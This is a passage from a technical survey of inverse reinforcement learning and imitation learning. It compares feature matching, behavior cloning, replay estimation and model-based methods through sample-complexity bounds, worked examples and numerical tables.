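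The saving in computation is also smaller than the paper suggests, at least in the version with a theorem. After every episode, this version evaluates the policy by going through all steps, states and actions, which takes about as much arithmetic as finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps. The benefit is clearer with neural networks, where planning requires a long training run but an update takes only a few gradient steps.

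In simulated control tasks with 10 demonstrations, the neural-network version outperformed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also updates its policy only a little in each round. A version with linear rewards did almost as well as one with neural-network rewards. The paper's introduction wrongly credits the projection algorithm to Syed, Bowling and Schapire and MWAL to Abbeel and Ng, but a later section credits them correctly.

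Maximum-entropy methods have changed in the same way. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) contrasts the older algorithms, which compute a precise policy for every reward, with a 2022 method that takes several policy-improvement steps between reward updates.

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the expert's feature expectations minus the apprentice's as reward weights, as the projection algorithm does. A network learns successor features, which are the expected discounted feature totals that follow each action in each state. Their dot product with the weights gives the action's value, so the method doesn't have to learn a new value function when the weights change. It then updates the policy with one gradient step.

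In effect, the method runs gradient descent on the distance to the expert's totals. In the three-destination example, a policy that mostly goes to A shifts gradually toward B, whereas full planning switches abruptly from one to the other. The apprentice therefore doesn't need to mix old policies. But the distance is not a convex function of a neural network's parameters, so gradient descent can stop at a poor match. The projection algorithm does not have this problem when planning is exact and the target is attainable.

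Jain and colleagues trained their method on ten simulated control tasks, using one demonstration per task with no recorded actions. Its average normalized score was 16% higher than its competitors'. The method also learns the features, which Abbeel and Ng assume are known.

### Starting from the expert's states

A learner that improves its policy by trial and error may first have to find the reward. Suppose only one sequence of 20 turns leads through a maze, with four choices at each turn. A learner that starts from the entrance every time may need about 4²⁰, or a trillion, attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, the number of interactions standard methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

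The demonstrations show where a good policy goes, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner in states that the expert visited. One of their algorithms works backwards. It learns what to do at the last step from the expert's states at that step, then learns the step before, and so on to the beginning. For a task of T steps, each of the T stages needs a number of interactions proportional to

T³|A|²/ε²,

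apart from a logarithmic factor. With 20 steps, four actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 13 million per stage.

The drawback is that errors can accumulate faster, because the learner trains only on the expert's states and an early mistake may take it to states it has not trained on. If ε is the average training error, the final policy can fall short of the expert by εT² over T steps, compared with εT for standard methods. With an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, the shortfall can be 10 instead of 0.1.

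Copying the expert's actions has the same worst case, but Swamy and colleagues give an example where the backward algorithm does better. A vehicle can drive in three rows, the upper two are rewarded, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learned policy for the second step moves the vehicle down one row in 10% of runs, and the vehicle stays there for the rest of the 100 steps. A policy that copies the expert drives straight at the first step and loses 9.9 in reward on average. The backward algorithm tries out the later policies before it chooses the first action, so it finds that moving up first avoids the loss.

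A variant called FILTER combines starts from the expert's states with ordinary starts. Its loss is at most the smaller of the two limits, one for each kind of start, calculated from the training error for that kind. Swamy and colleagues say, however, that it is hard to prove how small both errors will be. With 25 demonstrations, FILTER learned faster than the standard method in four of five simulated environments. Starting from the expert's states half the time worked best in the walking and running tasks, but always starting from them was better in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

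These methods need a simulator that can start from any state. A physical robot cannot start from an arbitrary state, but an apprentice that knows the transition model can simulate from one. If the model is small enough for value iteration, the apprentice has no exploration problem. Starting from the expert's states helps when the model is too large for value iteration.

Swamy and colleagues also point out that the policy found for the current reward only has to be as good as the expert's, not optimal. The older algorithms can use this too. The projection algorithm's iteration bound holds as long as each new policy scores at least as high as the target under the current weights w. The target's score, w·μ̂_E, is known, so each planning call can end as soon as a policy reaches it. MWAL can stop there too and still do nearly as well as the expert, but it then loses its guaranteed advantage v*.

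### Recovering the reward without a loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the alternation between reward and policy. It begins with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. The network learns from the demonstrations which direction to change an action in to make it more typical of the expert.

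For an expert who maximizes reward plus β times entropy, that direction reveals how the action's long-term value changes. It is the continuous counterpart of the odds between A and B, from which one can calculate the difference between their values. The method then continues in three steps:

1. It trains a network Q(s,a) whose slopes match those directions and which scores the expert's actions above nearby ones. From Q it computes a value V(s) for each state.
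2. It estimates a correction to Q and V for each state, because the slopes show how actions compare within a state but not how good the state is.
3. It calculates the reward as Q(s,a) minus γ times the expected value of the next state.

On four groups of simulated tasks, including a robot hand and a kitchen, the method was two to three times as fast as the fastest alternatives in most settings, and it recovered rewards at least as well. The gain from removing the loop is modest, though many of the newer methods had already replaced full planning with a shorter computation.

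The method depends heavily on the assumption about the expert. Step 2 also has no unique answer, because changing the correction adds potential shaping to the reward, which leaves the expert's behavior the same. Demonstrations from one environment therefore cannot determine the correction.

Swamy and colleagues had earlier criticized methods that obtain the reward from Q. Because Q depends on how the environment responds to actions, such methods have to learn this information and then subtract it. It is also unclear whether they would recover the same reward from experts in different environments.

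### Faster iterations on a quantum computer

Ambainis and Lim keep Abbeel and Ng's loop and try to speed up the work inside it. Their classical version uses sampling to choose the weights, plan and estimate feature expectations. Its running time per iteration, apart from logarithmic factors, is

(k + |S||A|) / ((1−γ)⁷ ε⁶ (ε² − ε_P)),

where ε_P is the planning error and ε is below 1. For the quantum version, it is

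(√k + |S|√|A|) / ((1−γ)¹⁶ ε²⁴ (ε² − ε_P)^0.5).

The quantum version is quadratically faster in the number of features and the number of actions, but not in the number of states. Both versions have the same bound on the number of iterations. The quantum computer needs a memory that it can query for many features and transitions at once.

The quantum version's dependence on accuracy and horizon outweighs this gain. On the 128 by 128 grid with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and a negligible planning error, the quantum formula is about 7 × 10²² times larger than the classical one, although its numerator is only half as large. Even with γ = 0.9, the quantum version would be faster only with more than about 2 × 10²⁸ actions per state. These formulas are upper bounds. Ambainis and Lim attribute the high powers to the strict accuracy that their proof requires of some subroutines, so a better analysis might lower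 those powers.

The classical formula also overestimates the computation, because it multiplies the number of state-action pairs by factors that come from other steps. In the proof, estimating the feature expectations takes about k/(ε⁶(1−γ)⁷) operations. On the grid with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, that is over a million times as many operations as planning takes. An apprentice that knows the transition model can avoid most of these operations by computing its feature expectations from the occupancy measure.

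## Whether matching features needs fewer demonstrations than copying actions

Behavior cloning is the most direct way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, then uses the classifier as the policy. It needs no features, transition model or planning calls. Apprenticeship learning, which uses all three, needed fewer demonstrations on Abbeel and Ng's grid. Whether it does in general depends on how much is known about the reward, how simple the expert's policy is, and how small the loss has to be.

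Most results on this question concern undiscounted runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. H then replaces the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and an apprentice can lose at most H relative to the expert. With all constants and ln(1/δ) set to 1, as in the rates below, Syed and Schapire's 2007 bound for matching k features limits the loss to H√((ln k)/m) after m demonstrations. So (H/ε)² ln k demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below ε.

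### How copying errors add up

Suppose the classifier picks the wrong action with probability q at each step of an expert's run, which lasts H steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the apprentice to unfamiliar states, where it earns nothing for the rest of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the resulting loss. The first mistake comes at step t with probability q(1−q)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses the apprentice H−t+1 in reward, so the expected loss is about qH²/2 when mistakes are rare.

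This argument assumes a deterministic expert. Syed and Schapire also allowed experts that choose actions at random in their 2010 paper, *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. They proved that an apprentice following a deterministic classifier with error rate q loses at most 2√q·H². The proof uses a threshold s. In states where the expert takes the classifier's action with probability at least 1−s, following the classifier loses at most sH². All other states make up at most a fraction q/s of the expert's visits at each step, so they add at most (q/s)H² to the loss. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at s = √q.

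For an expert close to optimal, the loss is at most 4qH³ plus the expert's own shortfall. An optimal expert may choose between two actions with equal probability, which makes a deterministic classifier wrong half of the time, but these errors cause no loss because both actions must be optimal. This bound and the one for an arbitrary expert both fall below H, the largest possible loss, at an error rate of 1/(4H²), or 0.25% when H = 10. At a quarter of that rate, the bound is 5 for an arbitrary expert and 2.5 for an optimal one.

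Syed and Schapire conclude that imitating a good expert takes fewer demonstrations. This advantage applies only to experts that randomize, since one of their lemmas gives a bound of qH² for any deterministic expert, good or bad. For randomizing experts that are not close to optimal, the √q bound is weak. If an expert takes a second action in 1% of its visits to every state, no deterministic classifier can have an error rate q below 1%, so the bound is at least 0.2H², which exceeds H for any run longer than five steps.

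### Finite state spaces and unrestricted rewards

Rajaraman and colleagues express the loss in terms of the number of demonstrations instead of the classifier's error. They assume a finite set of states, a deterministic expert whose rule may change from step to step, and a reward that can take any value between 0 and 1 at each step, for each state and action.

Cloning then errs only in states that don't appear in the recordings. If the expert reaches a state at some step with probability p, that state is absent from all m recordings with probability (1−p)ᵐ. The product p(1−p)ᵐ is at most 1/m, so the error rate summed over all states is at most |S|/m, and the loss is at most |S|H²/m. No method that lacks the transition model can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during m runs of its own. In a state absent from its data, it has no information about what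 the expert would do or where any action leads.

The same rate holds for experts who randomize, apart from a factor of log m, if the apprentice copies the observed action frequencies instead of the most likely action. The expert does not have to be good. The √q in Syed and Schapire's bound therefore comes from using a deterministic classifier and measuring its errors one step at a time.

An apprentice that knows the transition model can instead match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action at each step. The recorded frequencies of |S| states are off by about √(|S|/m) in total, and this error can recur at all H steps. The rates for a deterministic expert are:

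- **Cloning:** |S|H²/m.
- **Matching the recorded frequencies:** H√(|S|/m).
- **Mimic-MD,** Rajaraman and colleagues' own method, which combines copying and matching: the smaller of |S|H^1.5/m and H√(|S|/m).
- **Lower bound for any method that knows the transition model:** |S|H/m.

The matching rate contains |S| where Syed and Schapire's has ln k, because the reward is much less restricted. If each state can have a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2^|S| possible rewards, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 0.7|S|. With k features whose weights have a total size of at most 1, checking k totals is enough.

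By these rates, reaching a loss of ε takes |S|H²/ε demonstrations with cloning and |S|H²/ε² with matching. Matching therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when ε is above 1 and more when ε is below 1. Mimic-MD needs fewer than cloning at every ε, and fewer than plain matching when ε is below √H.

### When matching copies chance

Matching converges slowly because it treats the recorded averages as exact. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, show this in a problem with two states, s₁ and s₂. The expert always takes the green action, which leads to either state with equal probability. The run then stays in that state, earning a reward of 1 per step in s₁ and nothing in s₂.

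Suppose that runs start in either state equally often, and that a red action, available in s₂, always leads back to s₂. Suppose also that 55 of 100 recorded runs end up in s₂, as can easily happen by chance. An apprentice that takes the red action in 20% of the runs it starts in s₂ also ends up there in 55% of all runs. It then matches the recorded state frequencies at every later step, with only a small mismatch in its first action. Over 100 later steps, its total reward is 5 lower than the expert's. A cloning apprentice sees only green actions in both states, copies them, and gets the same reward as the expert.

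In general, the recorded frequencies are off by about 1/√m, and this error can recur for H steps. The loss can therefore be about H/√m, so plain matching cannot guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than 1/√m, even with two states.

Feature matching has the same weakness. If the only feature is being in s₁, the feature's recorded total is 45 instead of 50, and the projection algorithm aims for 45. MWAL would avoid this mistake here if its designer specified that being in s₁ is good, because a total of 50 would then count as better than the expert's recorded 45.

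Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues also give an example in which cloning does worse. The expert always takes an action that returns it to a random state in a large group, and the recordings cover only some of those states. In the others, cloning has nothing to copy, while a matching apprentice takes the action that leads back to the recorded states. Training both and keeping the better one doesn't solve the problem, because both methods do badly overall if a coin flip at the start decides which of the two examples the apprentice faces.

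### Replaying the expert's actions in the model

In the two-state example, the apprentice has enough information to recognize the bad luck. It saw the expert take the green action in both states, and the transition model says that this action leads to s₂ half of the time. Replay estimation uses this information as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. From the first half, note which action the expert took in each state at each step.
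3. Simulate many runs that take the noted actions, and end a run when it reaches a state without one.
4. Use these runs to estimate how often the expert visits each state before it first reaches a state without a noted action.
5. Use the second half of the demonstrations to estimate the visits from that point on.
6. Add the two estimates and match the sum.

The second half is necessary because, by construction, every state reached in the first half has a noted action. In the example both states have noted actions, so the estimate comes entirely from simulation and is close to 50%. The apprentice therefore has no reason to take the red action. If it has the exact transition probabilities, it can calculate the averages in step 4 without simulating anything.

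Only the estimate in step 5 still depends on the luck of the recordings, and it covers a small part of the expert's behavior. By step t, at most a fraction |S|t/m of the expert's runs have reached a state without a noted action. Estimating frequencies that add up to this fraction gives an error of about

√(|S|/m) · √(|S|t/m) = |S|√t/m.

Summing over all H steps gives |S|H^1.5/m, the rate of Mimic-MD. That method uses the same estimate and also forces the apprentice to take every noted action.

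Estimates of feature expectations can benefit in the same way. Suppose the expert is deterministic and only 1% of its runs reach a state without a noted action. The part of a feature total that still needs estimating from recordings then has a standard deviation of at most about H/10 per run, compared with up to H/2 for the whole total. The projection algorithm and MWAL discard the expert's individual actions. Using these actions would require no extra demonstrations, and both algorithms could use the improved estimate without any other change.

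Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues extend replay estimation to problems where the apprentice cannot list the states. Instead of checking whether a state has a recorded expert action, they score how well the apprentice knows the expert's action there. For linear policies with d parameters, the loss is at most about H^1.5·d^1.25/m. The method also improved performance on several simulated control tasks.

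### Is H^1.5 the limit?

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that Mimic-MD can run in polynomial time, and that no method can improve on its dependence on H when there are at least three states. The proof relates imitation to the simpler task of estimating the expert's value under every possible reward. An apprentice that can estimate these values within ε can find a policy that loses at most 2ε.

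An example illustrates the limit. A run waits in a start state and moves to a junction with probability 1/m at each step, where m is the number of recorded demonstrations. At the junction, the expert turns either left, to a state with a reward of 1 per step, or right, to a state with no reward. Its choice can depend on the step at which it arrives. For about 37% of the possible arrival times, none of the recordings shows which way the expert turns, so the apprentice has to guess.

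Each guess affects about one run in m. Wrong guesses in opposite directions partly cancel, so the error in the expected reward at step t is about √t/m, not t/m. Adding these errors over the H steps of a run gives about H^1.5/m.

An optimal expert would always turn left, so a single recorded turn would be enough to learn its policy. Assuming an optimal expert, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues reduce the loss in this example to H/m, up to a logarithmic factor. For three-state problems with a reward only at the last step, they reduce the loss to 1/m. They leave open whether a loss of |S|H/m is achievable in every problem with a known transition model. Without the transition model, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

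### One policy class for the whole run

The factor H² in the cloning rate comes partly from letting the expert follow an unrelated rule at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume instead that the apprentice knows a class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The apprentice picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic, the loss is at most

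H ln|Π|/m.

If each policy fixes one action for each state, there are |A|^|S| candidate policies, so ln|Π| is |S| ln|A|, which does not depend on H. The loss then grows in proportion to H. If the policy can use a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| is H times larger and the loss again grows in proportion to H², in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

The proof avoids compounding errors by bounding the loss over whole runs. The loss is at most H times the probability that the apprentice and the expert disagree somewhere in a run. They behave identically until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings are therefore direct evidence of this probability, even though they contain none of the apprentice's mistakes.

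Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about H/m. This holds with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even if the apprentice knows the transition model or can ask the expert for advice. For a small class of deterministic policies, knowing the transition model therefore cannot reduce the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

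Experts that randomize are harder to copy. The worst-case rate is H√(ln|Π|/m), the same form as the rate for matching features but with the number of policies in place of the number of features. The loss is smaller if the expert's random choices make little difference to its later reward.

In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the range of the total reward was the same for every horizon. As the theory predicts, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with the horizon.

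### The two approaches in numbers

The table applies these rates to Abbeel and Ng's grid, which has 16,384 cells, 64 regions and four moves. It assumes H = 100 and a deterministic expert, and sets all constants to 1.

| What the apprentice knows | Method | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features | Matching | 416 | 41,589 | 4.2 million |
| The expert follows one of 1,000 listed policies | Cloning | 69 | 691 | 6,908 |
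| The expert has one action per region | Cloning | 887 | 8,872 | 88,723 |
| The expert has one action per cell | Cloning | 227,130 | 2.3 million | 22.7 million |
| Nothing about the reward or the policy | Matching | 1.6 million | 164 million | 16.4 billion |
| Nothing about the reward or the policy | Mimic-MD | 1.6 million | 16.4 million | 164 million |
| Nothing about the reward or the policy | Cloning | 16.4 million | 164 million | 1.6 billion |

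Matching 64 features needs fewer demonstrations than cloning whenever

ε > H ln k / ln|Π|.

If the expert can take any action in each cell, this threshold is 0.018, so matching needs fewer demonstrations at any accuracy one is likely to want. If the expert takes the same action throughout each region, the threshold is 4.7. If it follows one of 1,000 listed policies, the threshold is 60, and cloning needs fewer demonstrations unless it is acceptable for the apprentice to lose more than half of the maximum reward.

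Syed and Schapire's bound has a constant of 18, and Foster and colleagues' has a constant of 8. Including these constants would shift the thresholds slightly in favor of cloning but would not change the pattern.

A small policy class helps only if it contains the expert's policy. On this grid, a class with one action per region does not contain it. The optimal policy depends on the route to the rewarding regions, so it is complicated even though the reward is simple. This favors matching features over copying actions.

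### Restricting the rewards or restricting the policies

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of assumption in single-step problems, where the learner sees a question and gives an answer. Several answers may be correct, and the learner needs to give only one. The paper's main application is training language models on example answers.

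Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten correct answers each, and the expert picks evenly among the correct answers it likes. Each question has 1,023 possible sets of liked answers, so ln|Π| is about 6,930 even if the learner already knows which answers are correct. A method designed to reproduce the expert's choices has to learn these preferences, although they don't affect the reward.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, for an optimal expert, assuming a small class of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Each candidate policy defines a reward that assigns 1 to the answers the policy might give and 0 to all others, so a small policy class always yields a reward class that is no larger. But a small reward class can allow very many optimal policies, and choosing the policy with the highest likelihood can then fail.

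Their own algorithm takes about ln|R|/ε demonstrations from an optimal expert, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. If the expert falls short of the optimum by Δ, the number rises to about

Δ ln|R|/ε² + ln|R|/ε.

Syed and Schapire's 2007 method, adapted to a single step, needs ln|R|/ε² demonstrations in either case. The faster rate would remove much of cloning's advantage at high accuracy, but it does not carry over directly to k features with unknown weights, because the class R must contain the true weighted sum and not just the individual features. This makes ln|R| roughly proportional to k. With 64 features, 64/ε is smaller than (ln 64)/ε² only if ε is below about 0.065.

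Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study longer runs. Their learner has a class of candidate rewards and a class of candidate transition models, each containing the true one, and it can try out its own policies in the environment. The total reward of a run is at most 1, so ε is a fraction of the maximum. If σ² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward, the learner needs about

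σ² ln|R|/ε² + ln|R|/ε

demonstrations. In the extreme case of a single candidate reward, it needs none. Li and colleagues recommend matching when the reward has a simple structure, and cloning when a simple deterministic expert acts in a complicated random environment. Chance events in the environment affect the averages that matching must estimate, but they do not change which action a deterministic expert takes in a given state.

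They call this difference fundamental and describe the 1/ε rate for finite state spaces as a special case. The difference appears to be less general than that, because replay estimation with a known transition model achieves a 1/ε rate in random environments, including for linear policies when the state space is not finite. The slower rate comes from matching raw averages without using the recorded actions, so it does not limit every method that uses a model.

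Li and colleagues also tested their method on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. On the most complex one, a humanoid, their method earned an average reward of 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while cloning earned 343. On a one-legged hopper the gap was much smaller, 3,451 against 2,857. These averages come from only three training runs, and the gaps could be due to a shortage of demonstrations, the difficulty of fitting a neural network, or both.

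### Fast rates for linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to a setting close to Abbeel and Ng's, with a known transition model and a reward linear in known features. Their learner models the expert as maximizing reward plus entropy. It finds the reward weights that minimize the gap between the best achievable value of this objective and the reward computed from the recorded feature totals.

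A later analysis proves that the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, whereas earlier analyses, including Syed and Schapire's, gave 1/√m. The result doesn't assume that the expert visits every state. If the expert does not fit the model, the error is relative to the best policy the model can represent.

The worst-case loss in reward may not shrink at this faster rate. The rate applies to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the expert's and the apprentice's distributions over runs are, and to the squared error of the weights, so the error itself still shrinks like 1/√m. An expert that maximizes reward plus entropy always randomizes, and for such experts Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss contains the square root of a similar distance. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the divergence by a factor of 100 but the bound on the loss by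 a factor of only about 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare their method with choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. For each recorded run, the two objectives differ by the luck in its transitions, meaning the value of each state reached minus the value expected beforehand. This luck is zero when transitions are deterministic, so the methods then agree. With random transitions, the likelihood leaves the luck out, much as replay estimation does. But maximizing the likelihood is then not a convex problem, and it is unclear whether it can always be solved efficiently.

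Knowing the transition model can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed when an apprentice must match more than the expert's average reward. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) match the whole distribution of total reward so that the apprentice takes the same risks as the expert. Their main results assume a finite state space and a known reward. In this setting, their method for known transitions needs substantially fewer demonstrations than a version of cloning that also tracks the reward so far.

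### Asking the expert for advice

An expert that answers questions during the apprentice's own runs can provide information that recordings lack. The benefit depends on how easily the apprentice can recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues define μ as the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For an expert with a separate rule at each step, asking for advice reduces the loss from about |S|H²/m to μ|S|H/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is as large as H and asking doesn't help, which is why Rajaraman and colleagues found no benefit in the worst case.

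Advice can also help an apprentice that cannot represent the expert's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume that the apprentice has a class of functions containing the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the expert continues from there. This is enough to imitate the expert with advice, but from recordings alone the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. They also prove that a class containing the true reward is not enough in runs of several steps, even with advice. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice can manage with such a class because it can plan with the transition model.

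The guarantee requires a number of questions proportional to H⁵Q⁴/ε⁴, where Q is the largest possible total reward. With H = Q = 100 and ε = 10, this is 10¹⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The experiments needed far fewer questions. With ten rounds of advice, the method did better than copying the expert's actions, and its advantage was largest when the apprentice's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

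*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a related lower bound for apprentices that learn only from recorded demonstrations. In its example, the expert usually gives an answer that the apprentice cannot produce, and only the expert's rare other answers show which of the remaining options is better. The rarer these answers are, the more demonstrations the apprentice needs.

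Advice is less useful if it is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by random ones from a known distribution. Even an apprentice that can ask for advice then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H/ε², although the proof uses deterministic transitions and only two candidate policies.

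## What happens when the transition model or the features are wrong

Matching features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed because the apprentice is given the transition model and the features. If either is wrong, the apprentice can lose reward no matter how many demonstrations it receives.

### From one-step errors to wrong totals

Suppose that for every state and action, the model assigns at most a fraction e of the probability to the wrong next states. We can then pair each real run of a policy with a simulated one, so that two runs in the same state stay together at the next step with probability at least 1−e. After t steps, at least (1−e)ᵗ of the pairs are still together. Features lie between 0 and 1, so separated runs differ by at most 1 per step, and the error in a feature's discounted total is at most

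Σ γᵗ(1 − (1−e)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e)).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this bound and shows that no smaller one is possible. In the paper's example, the real system stays forever in a state with value 1, while in the model it moves, with probability e at each step, to a state with value 0. The wrong model has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−e).

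The older bound, the simulation lemma, is γe/(1−γ)². It adds new errors even after all the runs have separated. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, where a discounted total can reach 100.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 10% | 990 | 91 |

For runs of fixed length, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a similar simple bound, in which the model's distribution over states after H steps is off by at most the smaller of H·e and 1. With e = 1% and H = 100, this bound equals 1, so the distribution could be completely wrong, while the pairing argument limits the error to 63%.

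The expert's totals come from real runs, so a wrong model distorts only the apprentice's totals. Let Δ be the largest such distortion. In the model, the expert's policy has totals within Δ of the recorded ones, apart from sampling error, so an apprentice that minimizes the largest gap can also get within Δ. Running its policy in the real environment can add another Δ, so a wrong model adds at most 2Δ to the gap between the apprentice's totals and the expert's. Keeping this below 10 at γ = 0.99 requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.05% of the probability at each step.

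Errors that occur only once do less harm. In the three-destination example, suppose that 10% of trips to B really end at A, but the model omits this. The expert chooses A and B equally often and ends up at A in 55% of runs. Under the model, this implies that the expert chose A in 55% of runs, so the apprentice does the same and ends up there in 59.5%. The loss is at most 0.045.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the model needs to be accurate only in the states the policy visits. It suggests that when learned models predict long runs badly, the likely cause is a one-step error that is not small in the sense the theory requires, rather than accumulated errors. An apprentice has difficulty keeping its model accurate in the visited states, because every planning call can produce a policy that visits new ones.

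The expert may also have performed in a different environment, such as a car with different brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum-entropy learner that matches how often the expert visits each state. Compared with demonstrations from the learner's own environment, the mismatch costs at most

γ|R|max/(1−γ)² · d,

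where |R|max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest total absolute difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities. They note that the bound also shows how accurate a learned simulator has to be. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between −1 and 1, keeping the loss below 10 requires d of about 0.001, which again means misplacing about 0.05% of the probability.

If the learner's transitions differ from the expert's, the learner may be unable to match how often the expert visits each state. Viano and colleagues therefore train the learner against an adversary that can change the transitions within a set limit. In their experiments, this method was more stable than the standard one when the two environments differed.

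### Estimating the transitions from the demonstrations

Syed and Schapire sketch how MWAL could work without a given transition model:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded runs.
2. Keep the estimates for state-action pairs that the expert visited often.
3. Send every other pair to an artificial "dead state".
4. Run MWAL in this model.

This requires recording the expert's actions as well as the states. The number of demonstrations that is enough is on the order of

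|S|³|A|/(8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ).

The factor |S|³ comes from the number of visits needed to each state-action pair and the number of runs needed per visit. Estimating a pair's distribution over |S| possible next states to within ε takes about |S|²/ε² visits. The apprentice can ignore any of the |S||A| pairs that occur in less than a fraction ε/(|S||A|) of runs, since together they affect at most a fraction ε of runs. A pair just above that limit is visited about once every |S||A|/ε runs. Multiplying the visits by the runs per visit gives |S|³|A|/ε³ runs.

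On the 128 by 128 grid, with 16,384 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁶ demonstrations. With a known model, 14,126 were enough for a loss of at most 10. Even 8 × 10¹⁶ would not guarantee that loss, because ε here is an error in probabilities, and at γ = 0.99, misplacing 10% of the probability at every step can make a discounted total wrong by 91.

Much of this number comes from assuming that nothing is known about the transitions. If the apprentice knows which five cells can follow each move, 5² replaces |S|² and the formula gives about 4 billion. If it also knows that moves fail equally often everywhere, it has only one probability to estimate, and about 700,000 recorded moves, or 1,500 demonstrations of 460 steps, reduce the typical error to 0.05%. Partial knowledge of the transitions can be almost as useful as a complete model.

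The dead state discourages the apprentice from going where the model has no reliable data. If the dead state has the lowest possible value of every feature, it is the worst state under all nonnegative weights. Because it is artificial, it can have the lowest value of both a feature and that feature's negative.

But this caution also prevents improvement on the expert. In the three-destination example, the expert never goes to C, so the model sends any trip there to the dead state. MWAL mixes A and B, and never finds the policy that beats the expert by 0.1 in both features. Syed and Schapire say that the estimated model adds only O(ε) to the error in their theorem. This can hold if v* is the game value in the estimated model, which is 0 here, but not if it is the value in the real environment, which is 0.1. With the estimated model's value, the theorem still guarantees that the apprentice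 does nearly as well as the expert.

### Trying the policy out

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, let the apprentice collect data of its own. They assume that the reward is known and the transition model is not, the reverse of their 2004 paper. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the teacher's runs and estimate the teacher's average total reward.
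2. Fit a transition model to all the runs recorded so far.
3. Plan a nearly optimal policy in this model.
4. Run the policy on the real system.
5. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new runs to the data and return to step 2.

The apprentice never visits poorly known states just to learn about them. Earlier algorithms with guarantees did so deliberately, which Abbeel and Ng consider unacceptable for their autonomous helicopter. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of the helicopter's flight, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

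The algorithm uses data from failed policies to correct its model. The model predicts the teacher's performance accurately because the teacher's runs cover the states that affect that performance. In the model, the planned policy does at least about as well as the teacher. If it does much worse on the real system, the model must be wrong in states that the policy visits often enough to affect its performance, and the new runs supply data about these states. There are only finitely many state-action pairs to correct, so the failures must end.

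The guarantee limits three quantities: the teacher's runs, the number of iterations and the test runs in each iteration. All three are polynomial in the number of states and actions, the horizon and the inverse of the permitted loss. For the grid with 100-step runs, rewards between 0 and 1, a permitted loss of 10 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give

- 3 × 10²⁵ runs by the teacher,
- at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ iterations,
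- about 810,000 test runs in each iteration.

These numbers are useless for planning an experiment. A second version of the theorem covers continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. Its bounds depend on the dimension of the state instead of the number of states. Ng and others used a model of this form for a helicopter in 2004.

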